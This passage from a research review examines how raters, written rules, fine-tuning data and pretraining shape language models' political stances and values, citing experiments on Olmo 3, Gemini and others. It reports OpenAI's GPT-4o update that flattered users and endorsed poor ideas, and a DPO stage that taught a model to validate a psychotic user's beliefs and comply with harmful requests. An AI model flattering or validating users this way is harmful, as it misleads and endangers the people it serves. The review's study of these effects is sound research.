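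Some disagreements did depend on raters' politics or country. Raters with different politics differed most clearly over whether they liked cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details, and they also differed over environmental sustainability. Raters from different countries differed over responses that recommend traditional, cautious choices that respect authority. These differences are statistically reliable, but they concern everyday advice more than policy. If a developer replaced liberal raters with conservative ones, this analysis gives some reason to expect a change in how often the model offers spiritual reflections, but little basis for predicting what it would say about immigration.

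In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that people who rated the same response gave different ratings in 85% of cases. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. An uncensored model wrote the responses, so that raters would see some offensive ones. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale, and at least two people rated each response.

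Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants more so than white participants. But people within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for the toxicity ratings within the groups. Knowing that a rater is conservative therefore helps only a little in predicting how that rater will judge a particular response.

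### One model, different groups of raters

Ali and colleagues then trained models on each group's ratings, which comes close to testing the view directly. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white with Black raters, using the same number of ratings from each group on the same pool of responses. They repeated every comparison on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time.

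The models behaved differently depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than models trained on Black participants'. Each difference was limited to the quality that the raters had judged. For example, models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ reliably in emotional awareness.

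Conservatives gave the responses higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it, so higher marks for a quality do not always produce more of it in the model. One possible reason is that stricter raters mark down mediocre responses that lenient raters accept, which teaches the model to do better. If so, the models did not directly copy either group's values.

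How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points compared with the untrained models, while training on the majority's verdict cut it by 15.8. That 8.4-point difference is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed cut toxicity by just 3.9 points, but it also left much less data because raters disagreed about most responses. Developers' staff often make these decisions without thinking of them as choices about values.

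Ali and colleagues measured tone and did not ask the models about contested policies. A small exploratory experiment with PRISM came closer to testing opinions. In it, researchers used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, each on about 600 pairs from raters in one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. To find out whether raters pass on their country's opinions through choices about other subjects, they used only PRISM's unguided conversations, which they treated as neutral.

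They then gave the models questions from GlobalOpinionsQA, a collection drawn from international surveys, and compared each model's answers with those of people in the four countries. A score of 1 would have meant that the two distributions of answers were identical.

The experiment found no reliable effect on opinions. All four models scored about 0.74 against American and British opinion and 0.70 to 0.72 against Chilean and Mexican opinion. The American and British models were about 0.02 closer to their own country than to the others, while the Chilean and Mexican models were further from theirs. None of these differences was statistically significant. The British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

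The researchers did find small differences in style. The American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. But a classifier distinguished their texts with only 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

This result is weak evidence against a strong version of the view, in which any judgement by a rater carries that person's politics into the model. The model was very small, 600 pairs is little data, and the raters' choices were about unrelated matters. The partisan experiments in the last section used thousands of pairs that set political positions directly against each other. No comparable experiment here had Americans and Chileans label the same political responses.

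### Raters can only choose what they see

Even raters with strong and consistent views cannot express them if the responses they compare all take the same position. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model that writes the responses produces only secular replies, the raters' choices will contain no information about this preference.

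To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. They used two scales from research on global values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to individual self-expression. For each everyday request, participants chose among a response at either end of a scale, a balanced response, and a default response from a Llama model. Their preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. The models' range covered only 41% of the participants' scores.

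Preference datasets usually get their candidates by sampling several answers independently from one or more models. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four answers sampled this way from one model contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, so a rater who wanted a traditional answer usually could not choose one.

The researchers also tested how this affects training. They took prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge label every pair according to a single value, such as traditional values. The judge stood in for a group of raters who all share that value. They then trained two Llama models on the labels and measured how often each trained model's answers fitted the value better than the original model's.

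The fine-tuned models won only about half the time when responses were sampled independently, so the labels had almost no effect. The same happened with PRISM's original responses, even though they came from 21 different models. The researchers then had one model write four responses together and told it to "represent diverse values". The share of response sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and models trained on such responses won about 70–90% of the time. The pattern was the same for SFT, DPO and GRPO.

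The same judge applied the same standard in every run, so the difference came from the responses. Raters therefore decide only within limits set by whoever generates the responses. Community Alignment uses the more varied kind of responses for this reason. Movva and colleagues confirmed that its responses differ more in content, while PRISM's differ more in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question.

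### Whose opinions reward models favour

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, skipped the assistant and looked for opinions in seven openly available reward models. She gave each one the survey questions from OpinionQA together with every possible answer, and recorded the rewards. To turn the rewards *r*(*q*, *c*) for the answers *c* to a question *q* into a distribution, she used

P(*c*|*q*) = exp( *r*(*q*, *c*) ) / Σ<sub>*c*′</sub> exp( *r*(*q*, *c*′) ).

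She then compared this distribution with those of 60 groups of Americans, using the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced. A reward model scores any answer it is given, so this method avoids the refusals that can occur when testing assistants.

How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. In a similar test with PRISM's participants, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order. Agreement was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked near the top, while very liberal people, atheists, Hindus and Buddhists were near the bottom. Independents ranked above both Democrats and Republicans. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably move a reward model toward that group's views.

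This order is almost the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's models after human feedback, which were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. It looks more like their result for base models. If reward models passed a liberal lean from raters to assistants, we might expect them to show that lean too. But the comparison is loose, because Elle tested open reward models and OpenAI's are private.

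The order may also result partly from how it was measured. Suppose four answers to the immigration question earn rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The formula turns them into 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, which resembles a group whose members disagree. But if an assistant started with equal probabilities for the four answers, preference optimization with β = 0.1 would change those probabilities to 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% at the optimum. A reward model that looks undecided on this test could therefore give an assistant a clear opinion.

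Agreement among the seven models also does not show that their raters had similar views. Three of the models come from OpenAssistant and may share training data, and all seven started as pretrained language models. To separate the raters' influence from that of the starting model, researchers would need to train the same model on labels from different groups and repeat Elle's test on each copy.

### Labels from written rules

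Many labels now come from language models, as in the Olmo 3 recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of the field, contrasts HH-RLHF, which people labelled, with UltraFeedback, for which AI provided large-scale feedback at lower cost. When a model does the labelling, the people who write the criteria and choose the judge model have the influence.

Anthropic's researchers described an early version of this method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They wrote a short list of principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response, which they called a constitution. The method first has the model criticize and revise its own answers according to the principles, and trains it on the revised answers. The comparisons come next:

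1. The model writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A judge model reads the prompt, both responses and one principle picked at random from the list, as a multiple-choice question with the options A and B.
3. The probabilities that the judge gives to A and B become the label.
4. A reward model learns from these labels, and reinforcement learning follows as usual.

In the original work, the judge labelled comparisons about harmlessness, while people still labelled those about helpfulness. A related technique trains a model on written descriptions of a character and does not depend on comparisons.

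Suppose the principle is "choose the response that treats both sides of a political question more fairly", and the judge assigns 80% probability to a balanced answer about immigration and 20% to a one-sided one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this label corresponds to a difference in reward of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the principle were instead "choose the response that shows more concern for migrants", the judge could reverse the label on the same two answers.

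Rule-writers have less control when the principle is vague. "Choose the less harmful response" does not specify whether an argument for closing the border is harmful, so the judge's answer will depend on its own training. Two developers could use the same list with different judges and get different labels. Ali and colleagues also object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement among people and may impose a narrow set of values. A pool of human raters at least produces some conflicting labels, even if the arithmetic of pooled preferences means that training then suppresses the minority.

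Researchers can also work backwards from labels to rules. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model propose principles that would explain a set of human choices, so that people can inspect them for bias. Movva and colleagues compared these principles with their own features on five datasets. Of the method's top 50 principles, 28 were statistically significant predictors of the raters' choices, compared with 43 of the team's 50 features. The principles were mostly general, such as answering the question directly, and did not include the preference of LMArena's users for unsafe responses. A written list may therefore leave out some of what raters reward, including preferences that nobody would want to write down.

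### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested what happens when other people write the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the population, what principles an AI system should follow. Participants voted online on one another's statements and could add their own. The researchers merged similar statements with wide support and reworded them as principles that a judge model could apply.

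About half of the ideas in the public list also appeared in Anthropic's own list. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. They were also more likely than Anthropic's to describe what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each list by the same method. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on BBQ, a test of stereotypes about groups such as older people or religious minorities. On contentious topics, it more often recast the matter in positive terms where the other model refused. But the two models reflected similar political views on OpinionQA.

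This is one of the few experiments in which the rule-writers changed and the method stayed the same, and the political result is the opposite of what a strong version of the view predicts. But neither list included rules on which side the model should take on immigration or abortion, and the lists overlapped heavily. The experiment shows that new authors can change a model's biases and how it discusses difficult subjects. The partisan training experiments suggest that rules that took political sides would also change its opinions.

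### The GPT-4o update

A developer can also change whose judgement counts without changing any rater or rule. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the updated model flattered them and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning and that their balance affects the result. One update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company said these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

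Changing the weight of each reward signal can change which answer training favors. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, although neither the users nor the people who designed the main signal have changed their minds.

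OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release included none specifically for flattery. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the model.

The case is good evidence that the source of feedback can change an assistant's behaviour in unintended ways. It is weaker evidence about users' ratings in particular, because OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of these changes. A model that learns to agree with every user has picked up the raters' liking for agreement, but not their political views.

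## The view that demonstrations decide and comparisons add little

Raters and rule-writers influence a model through comparisons, which usually come after supervised fine-tuning. By then the model may already have taken its positions from the example responses. Bhatia and colleagues defend this view in *Value Drifts*, where they tracked models' stances through both stages. They also found that comparisons can change those stances substantially when the chosen and rejected responses express different stances, which is rare in widely used datasets. A separate study of Olmo 3 found large changes in both stages, though it measured the model's priorities in responding to ordinary requests rather than its positions on issues.

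### Measuring drift

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They saved copies of each model at regular intervals during training and had every copy answer 550 questions five times each. The questions cover 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, climate change, religion and the death penalty. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing. Gemini 2.5 Pro also classified 25,000 of the answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's in 93% of cases.

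The study's first measure, drift magnitude, is the change in the share of answers that take stance *s* on topic *T* between the start *t* and the end *t*′ of a training stage:

*M*<sub>*s*</sub>(*t*, *t*′) = *v*<sub>*t*′</sub>(*T*)<sub>*s*</sub> − *v*<sub>*t*</sub>(*T*)<sub>*s*</sub>.

The second measure, drift time, is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. Suppose support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 over 1,000 training steps and enters the interval around its peak after 100. The drift magnitude is 0.15 and the drift time is 0.10. A share that rises and then falls back has a small drift magnitude, because the magnitude depends only on the values at the start and end of the stage.

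### WildChat and Alpaca

For SFT, the researchers trained each base model on one of two public datasets. The English part of WildChat gave them 255,751 training examples, with responses from GPT-3.5. Alpaca gave them 46,801, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 tasks and responses written by people. Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to teach it opinions.

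The two datasets still produced different stances. On immigration, training Llama 3B on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 0.38, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by only 0.01 and the share of supporting answers by 0.15. On the other topics, too, models trained on WildChat were more neutral and those trained on Alpaca were more supportive.

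Qwen 4B's answers to "Do you think we should close the gates and stop immigration?" changed with its training data. The base model said no, because immigrants bring skills and contribute to the economy. After training on WildChat, the model said that as an AI it had no personal opinions, and set out the arguments on both sides. After training on Alpaca, it called closing the gates a bad idea and praised the diversity that immigration brings.

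To see whether the datasets could explain this, Bhatia and colleagues searched them for examples similar in meaning to the test questions and classified the responses the same way. In WildChat 72.3% were neutral, and in Alpaca 67% were supportive, which fits what the models learned. "Support" refers to whatever the topic is, and the topics include the death penalty as well as abortion, so the Alpaca figure doesn't measure left-wing opinion. The researchers connect the high rate of support to a general tendency of synthetic training data to agree.

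Part of the change during SFT may also come from the model learning to answer questions at all. The researchers added "Response:" after each question to get the base models to answer, but this may not always have worked. Preference optimization starts from a model that already answers questions, so none of the change during that stage comes from learning to answer.

### What ordinary comparisons changed

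The researchers then continued training with PPO, DPO or SimPO on one of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback contains 60,908 pairs, with responses rated for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They cut HH-RLHF to the same size. They describe the resulting drift as minimal or absent, but the changes they report for UltraFeedback vary considerably.

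| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
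| Climate action | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

"Minimal" fairly describes PPO's effect on abortion but not SimPO's effect on climate action, where support rose by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. With PPO and SimPO, supporting answers replaced nearly all of them. With DPO, opposing answers replaced most of them on immigration and climate.

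Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a small value gap between chosen and rejected responses. They classified the stances in both preference datasets and found only minor differences within most pairs. The responses differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. If both responses in a pair support immigration equally, making one more likely than the other should not change the model's stance on immigration.

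A small value gap doesn't explain why neutral answers became less common every time. UltraFeedback's criteria may be responsible, since a response that declines to discuss abortion would probably score low on helpfulness. Comparisons could then teach a model to engage with contested questions even if none of them pairs a supporting answer with an opposing one. The study does not test this explanation.

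### Comparisons with a wide value gap

The researchers used 9,453 synthetic pairs of opposing responses to test whether the data or the algorithms had limited the drift. They took the prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and trained a separate copy of each model on each version of the labels. The table shows results for Llama 3B after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Method | Change in support, supporting responses chosen | Change in opposition, opposing responses chosen |
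|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | PPO | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | PPO | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| Death penalty | DPO | +0.30 | +0.81 |
| Death penalty | SimPO | −0.01 | −0.01 |

DPO made the same starting model support abortion in at least 84% of its answers or oppose it in at least 90%, depending only on which responses were labelled as preferred. Demonstrations therefore do not fix a model's opinions permanently. The new answers mostly replaced neutral ones, although no pair contained a neutral response. DPO did not always move opinions in the intended direction. On racism, choosing the supporting responses lowered support by 0.07.

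According to the paper's text, DPO moved the model only partway when the chosen stance was rare after SFT. The text gives 0.46 as the change in support for immigration, but the full results show that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06. A SimPO run from the same starting model lowered opposition by 0.03, so opposition must have started at about 3% or more, and DPO raised it to nearly half of all answers. The results for abortion and the death penalty fit the description even less well. Qwen 4B's results fit it better, since its support for immigration rose by 0.56 with one set of labels and its opposition rose by only 0.16 with the other.

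One explanation for the partial movement is that preference optimization multiplies the reference model's odds, so a rare stance needs a larger multiplier to become common. Bhatia and colleagues give a more complicated explanation based on DPO's gradient, which they say is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen response a high probability. But every pair has the same weight in that gradient at the start of training, however likely its responses are.

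Their account of β is also doubtful. For PPO, they report that a smaller β allows more drift, as the standard formula predicts. For DPO, they say their experiments confirm the opposite, that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference model. But both methods have the same theoretical optimum, and lowering β moves it further from the reference model. A short DPO run could behave differently, because β also multiplies the gradient, so a small β could mean small steps. However, optimizers such as Adam, which the researchers used for SFT and PPO, rescale the steps and largely cancel this effect. If the measurement is right, something about these runs must explain it.

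### Why the algorithms differed

The researchers think PPO changed little because its KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model. But DPO has the same penalty built into its optimum, and they set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO. Unless the rewards were on very different scales, the penalty should have restricted DPO more than PPO.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may also explain some of the differences. It was 0.00001 for DPO, 20 times the 0.0000005 used for PPO and SimPO. The researchers took these settings from earlier work on good practice, so a developer who follows the usual advice might well see the same differences. But the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from the algorithm.

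They attribute the limited drift under SimPO to training slowing once the chosen response is ahead of the rejected one by a fixed margin, γ. But when they varied γ, the drift stayed about the same. If the margin were limiting the drift, a larger one should have allowed more.

PPO also had much larger effects on models whose SFT used Alpaca. When opposing responses were the chosen ones, opposition rose by 0.42 on climate action and 0.54 on progressive economic policies. (The paper gives the same values for another model, apparently by mistake, so they need confirming.) One possible reason for the difference is that the reward model was trained only on one-sided responses. It could therefore rank the one-sided answers of an Alpaca-trained model, but it had not been trained to compare the neutral answers that a WildChat-trained model mostly gives.

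The experiment has no equivalent for demonstrations. WildChat and Alpaca lean heavily toward one stance, while the stances in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF are nearly balanced between chosen and rejected responses. Ordinary SFT may have had more effect because its data leaned more. To compare the stages themselves, researchers have to use the same political content in each, as Liu and colleagues did with survey questions.

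### Gemini after fine-tuning alone

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in a commercial model and described it in a short post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026). The team took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them with SFT on Gemini's own data mixture, and compared them with the released models.

The two kinds of model scored much alike on every test, which the team had not expected. They refused harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to harmful ones at similar rates, and behaved similarly in ethical dilemmas and on a programming task where a model could cheat.

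These tests concern safety, so they provide little evidence about opinions on abortion or immigration. The comparison also doesn't separate pretraining from SFT, so it cannot show which of the two produced the behaviour. The team warns against assuming that the findings apply to other model families or later versions of Gemini.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) reports different results. It tested Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter instruct model after each of five stages: pretraining, SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on ordinary instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning. The test used 43,960 requests, each of which makes the model favour one of two values without naming either. The 265 values include "playfulness & humor" and "mental health sensitivity".

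For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 sample responses, covering a scale from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it) for both values. A judge model used these samples to score Olmo's own response on the two scales, and the value with the higher score won that match. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results, with values in place of responses, and ranked all 265 values by its scores.

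The order changed substantially during instruction SFT and again during DPO. It changed less during reasoning SFT and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect because its rewards came only from checks such as whether an answer was correct.

The researchers report that SFT made the model safer, which they attribute partly to safety examples in the data. DPO then partly reversed this, lowering values such as "trauma responsiveness" in the ranking and raising values such as "luxury" and "goal orientation". In one troubling case, the model learned during DPO to validate the beliefs of a user with symptoms of psychosis. However, the researchers used their own judgement to sort values into safe and unsafe, and a model that gives more weight to someone's goals is not necessarily more dangerous.

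The study cites *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), by the AI company Goodfire, as independent support. Goodfire used sparse autoencoders to identify which response features the DPO data favoured, and found that these features correlated with changes in the model's behaviour. The curated data made the model comply more often with harmful requests.

### Refusals can look like values

A change in how often a model refuses can change how strongly it appears to support many values at once. If someone asks for help copying a protected work, refusing is the response that most favours "intellectual property rights". A model that refuses more often will therefore appear to support that value more, along with any other value best served by a refusal.

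The Olmo researchers gave each value a refusal score, which is the share of refusals among the sample responses that most favour that value. They compared these scores with how 12 leading models ranked the values. Claude models ranked values with high refusal scores near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them near the bottom. Much of the apparent difference in values between companies' models may reflect how readily each model refuses.

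The researchers therefore wrote a second test from requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and sample responses that contained no refusals. Values linked to refusal in the first test still tended to rise and fall together, though less closely. The researchers infer that a broader tendency toward caution connects these values.

### Predicting the change from the data

If the data determine a model's values, we should be able to predict from the dataset, before training, how those values will change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tests this for SFT and DPO. The paper represents each training example *d* as a list of numbers *u*<sub>*d*</sub>. For DPO, this is the representation of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For SFT, it is the representation of the example response minus that of the response the model would have given by itself.

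They also derived a direction *w*<sub>*v*</sub> for each value *v* from the sample responses. The predicted change is the average extent to which the examples in the dataset *D* point in that direction:

Δ̂(*v*) = (1/|*D*|) Σ<sub>*d*∈*D*</sub> *u*<sub>*d*</sub> · *w*<sub>*v*</sub>.

One version of the method took the numbers from the model's activations, which are the values the network computes as it reads a text. Another used gradients, and a third used a separate text-embedding model. The researchers trust only the order of the predictions, because a direction may contain something generic that any dataset would match. They compared the predicted order of changes with the actual order across several models and datasets.

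Most correlations were positive. Activations worked better for DPO and text embeddings for SFT. On a dataset of faulty computer code, the activations partly predicted a fall in some safety-related values, but the embeddings did not. A random 1% of a dataset gave about the same predictions as the whole, which suggests that the dataset's values are spread thinly across many examples. The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations are too simple. Part of the predictions' success may also come from predicting a general change in refusals.

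The predictions also failed for both of Olmo's own SFT stages, the cases that matter most for an account based on demonstrations. The researchers suggest that strong fine-tuning may overwrite so much of a model's behaviour that its earlier responses are a poor baseline.

The method's third failure, which is relevant to the value gap, was on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The chosen responses there are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training on them would make Olmo safer. Olmo became less safe, and even the chosen responses were much less safe than what it would have written. Suppose the chosen responses rate 4 out of 10 for safety, the rejected ones 2, and the model's own 8. Learning to write more like the chosen responses could then lower the model's rating. The effect of training therefore depends on how far the responses in a pair are from the model's own,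 as well as on how they differ from each other.

The starting model also mattered in another test. The researchers trained one copy of Olmo's SFT model on 16,000 of its DPO pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so the gap between preferred and rejected responses was the same size in both runs. Values linked to refusal clearly rose with the swapped labels, while the changes with the original labels were smaller and harder to predict. The researchers conclude that it was easier to make this model safer than to undo the caution it had learned during SFT.

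Mixed data can also hide an effect. Training on only the safer half of WildChat made Olmo safer than training on all of it. But Google DeepMind's next post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that filtering responses with undesirable properties out of SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. Developers may know that a trait came from the demonstrations without knowing which ones produced it.

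### Whether the studies conflict

*Value Drifts* and the Olmo study disagree about how much DPO changes a model, but they measured different things. *Value Drifts* examined positions on named issues, while the Olmo study examined priorities in ordinary requests, where politics may never come up. A model could become more willing to help with a risky plan and still describe both sides of the immigration debate.

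The results may have a common cause. If comparisons teach models to decline less often, a test of values would show less caution, and a test of stances would show fewer neutral answers. Olmo became less cautious after DPO, and neutral answers fell in all nine of the UltraFeedback results above. Some of those neutral answers may have been refusals, since Bhatia and colleagues note that GPT-3.5, which generated WildChat's responses, tends to give neutral answers in the style of a refusal. Olmo's intermediate models are public, so anyone could check this by asking them the 550 questions and counting refusals separately from balanced answers.

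"Large" also means different things under the two measures. Drift magnitude is a change in the share of answers, so 0.10 always means ten answers in a hundred. A ranking shows only which values moved past others, so if many values have nearly equal scores, a slight change in behaviour can reorder them. The datasets differ too. Many of Olmo's pairs compare a strong model's response with a much weaker model's, and the two responses could differ in caution as well as quality.

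In both studies, SFT changed the models a great deal, and the DPO results depended on what the SFT model already did. But demonstrations often come from other assistants. WildChat's responses came from GPT-3.5 and Alpaca's from text-davinci-003, both of which OpenAI had already post-trained. A model that learns neutrality from GPT-3.5 may be copying behavior that GPT-3.5 learned from OpenAI's comparisons, so an effect that appears during SFT in one model could have begun with preference data in another.

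## The view that pretraining sets the direction

On this view, a base model already leans one way on contested questions, and post-training strengthens the lean without setting its direction. The lean may come from text that people wrote before there were any assistants, just as an assistant may pick up a lean from the answers of an earlier one. Suppose a base model supports immigration in 60% of the answers that take a side, and the assistant built from it does so in 85%. The post-training data would explain the extra 25 points, but not why the base model already favoured immigration.

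The view is plausible because models see far more text in pretraining than in post-training. Preference optimization also multiplies the base model's existing odds of taking each position, so a position that the base model rarely takes is hard to train in. But Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while OpenAI's models with further training were closest to liberals, so the direction seemed to change on their test. Base models answer survey questions badly, however, so some researchers have examined the training text instead.

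### Left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, counted political documents in the training data of open models. The current version of the paper covers Olmo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, chosen because their pretraining data do not overlap. The researchers drew a random sample from each large dataset, excluding the code and mathematics sections, and kept only the English documents.

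Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They were instructed to consider its vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), its political positions, and what it emphasized or left out. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document got the other model's label. If one model chose left and the other chose right, the document got Gemma's label.

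| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci-Instruct-SFT | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci-Instruct-DPO | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

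All six datasets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The post-training datasets have a smaller share of political documents, but those documents lean further left. Pretraining still supplies far more political text in total, because Dolma 3 is 4.05 terabytes and the SFT data is 3 gigabytes.

Classification errors probably do not explain the imbalance. On news articles that experts had rated, the two models together identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, mostly because they misclassified left-leaning articles as neutral. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may therefore be higher.

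The researchers also checked the imbalance by looking at which news sites the documents came from. In the three datasets that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of the documents from rated outlets came from left-leaning ones. This support is weaker than it seems, because 74 of the 94 rated outlets (79%) counted as left-leaning. An outlet counted as left-leaning if even slightly more of its articles leaned left than right.

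### Do the answers match the data?

A count of left-leaning documents does not show which policies they support. To measure this, Ceron and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to label whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as expanded environmental protection or a restrictive migration policy. A dataset's score on a policy is (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents that support it and *O* is the number that oppose it. In RefinedWeb, 234 documents supported restricting migration and 280 opposed it, for a score of −0.09.

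To score the models, they used the 239 statements from voting-advice websites that Weeber and colleagues also used. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions, including negated and reversed ones, and sampled 30 answers to each version. A model's score on a policy is close to 1 or −1 if it almost always takes the same side, and close to 0 if it switches between sides. They then calculated the correlation between a dataset's eight scores and a model's.

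| Model | Data | Correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, including the final Olmo 3 Instruct model, whose answers also correlate at 0.93 with the DPO data. The Olmo base model's answers already correlate at 0.91 to 0.92 with its data, so Ceron and colleagues suggest that the match between data and answers is in place after pretraining.

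Each correlation rests on only eight policies, so the intervals are wide. The rise from 0.91 to 0.96 after SFT could easily be due to chance, and Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant. The researchers attribute Pythia's result to its many invalid answers.

A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. Suppose a base model scores 0.05, −0.05 and 0.10 on three policies, and the dataset scores 0.5, −0.5 and 1. The correlation is perfect, although the model hardly takes a side. The Olmo and Falcon base models each had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policies, and Pythia had none on four. Post-training may therefore still supply most of the opinion that users see, even when the base model's correlation is high.

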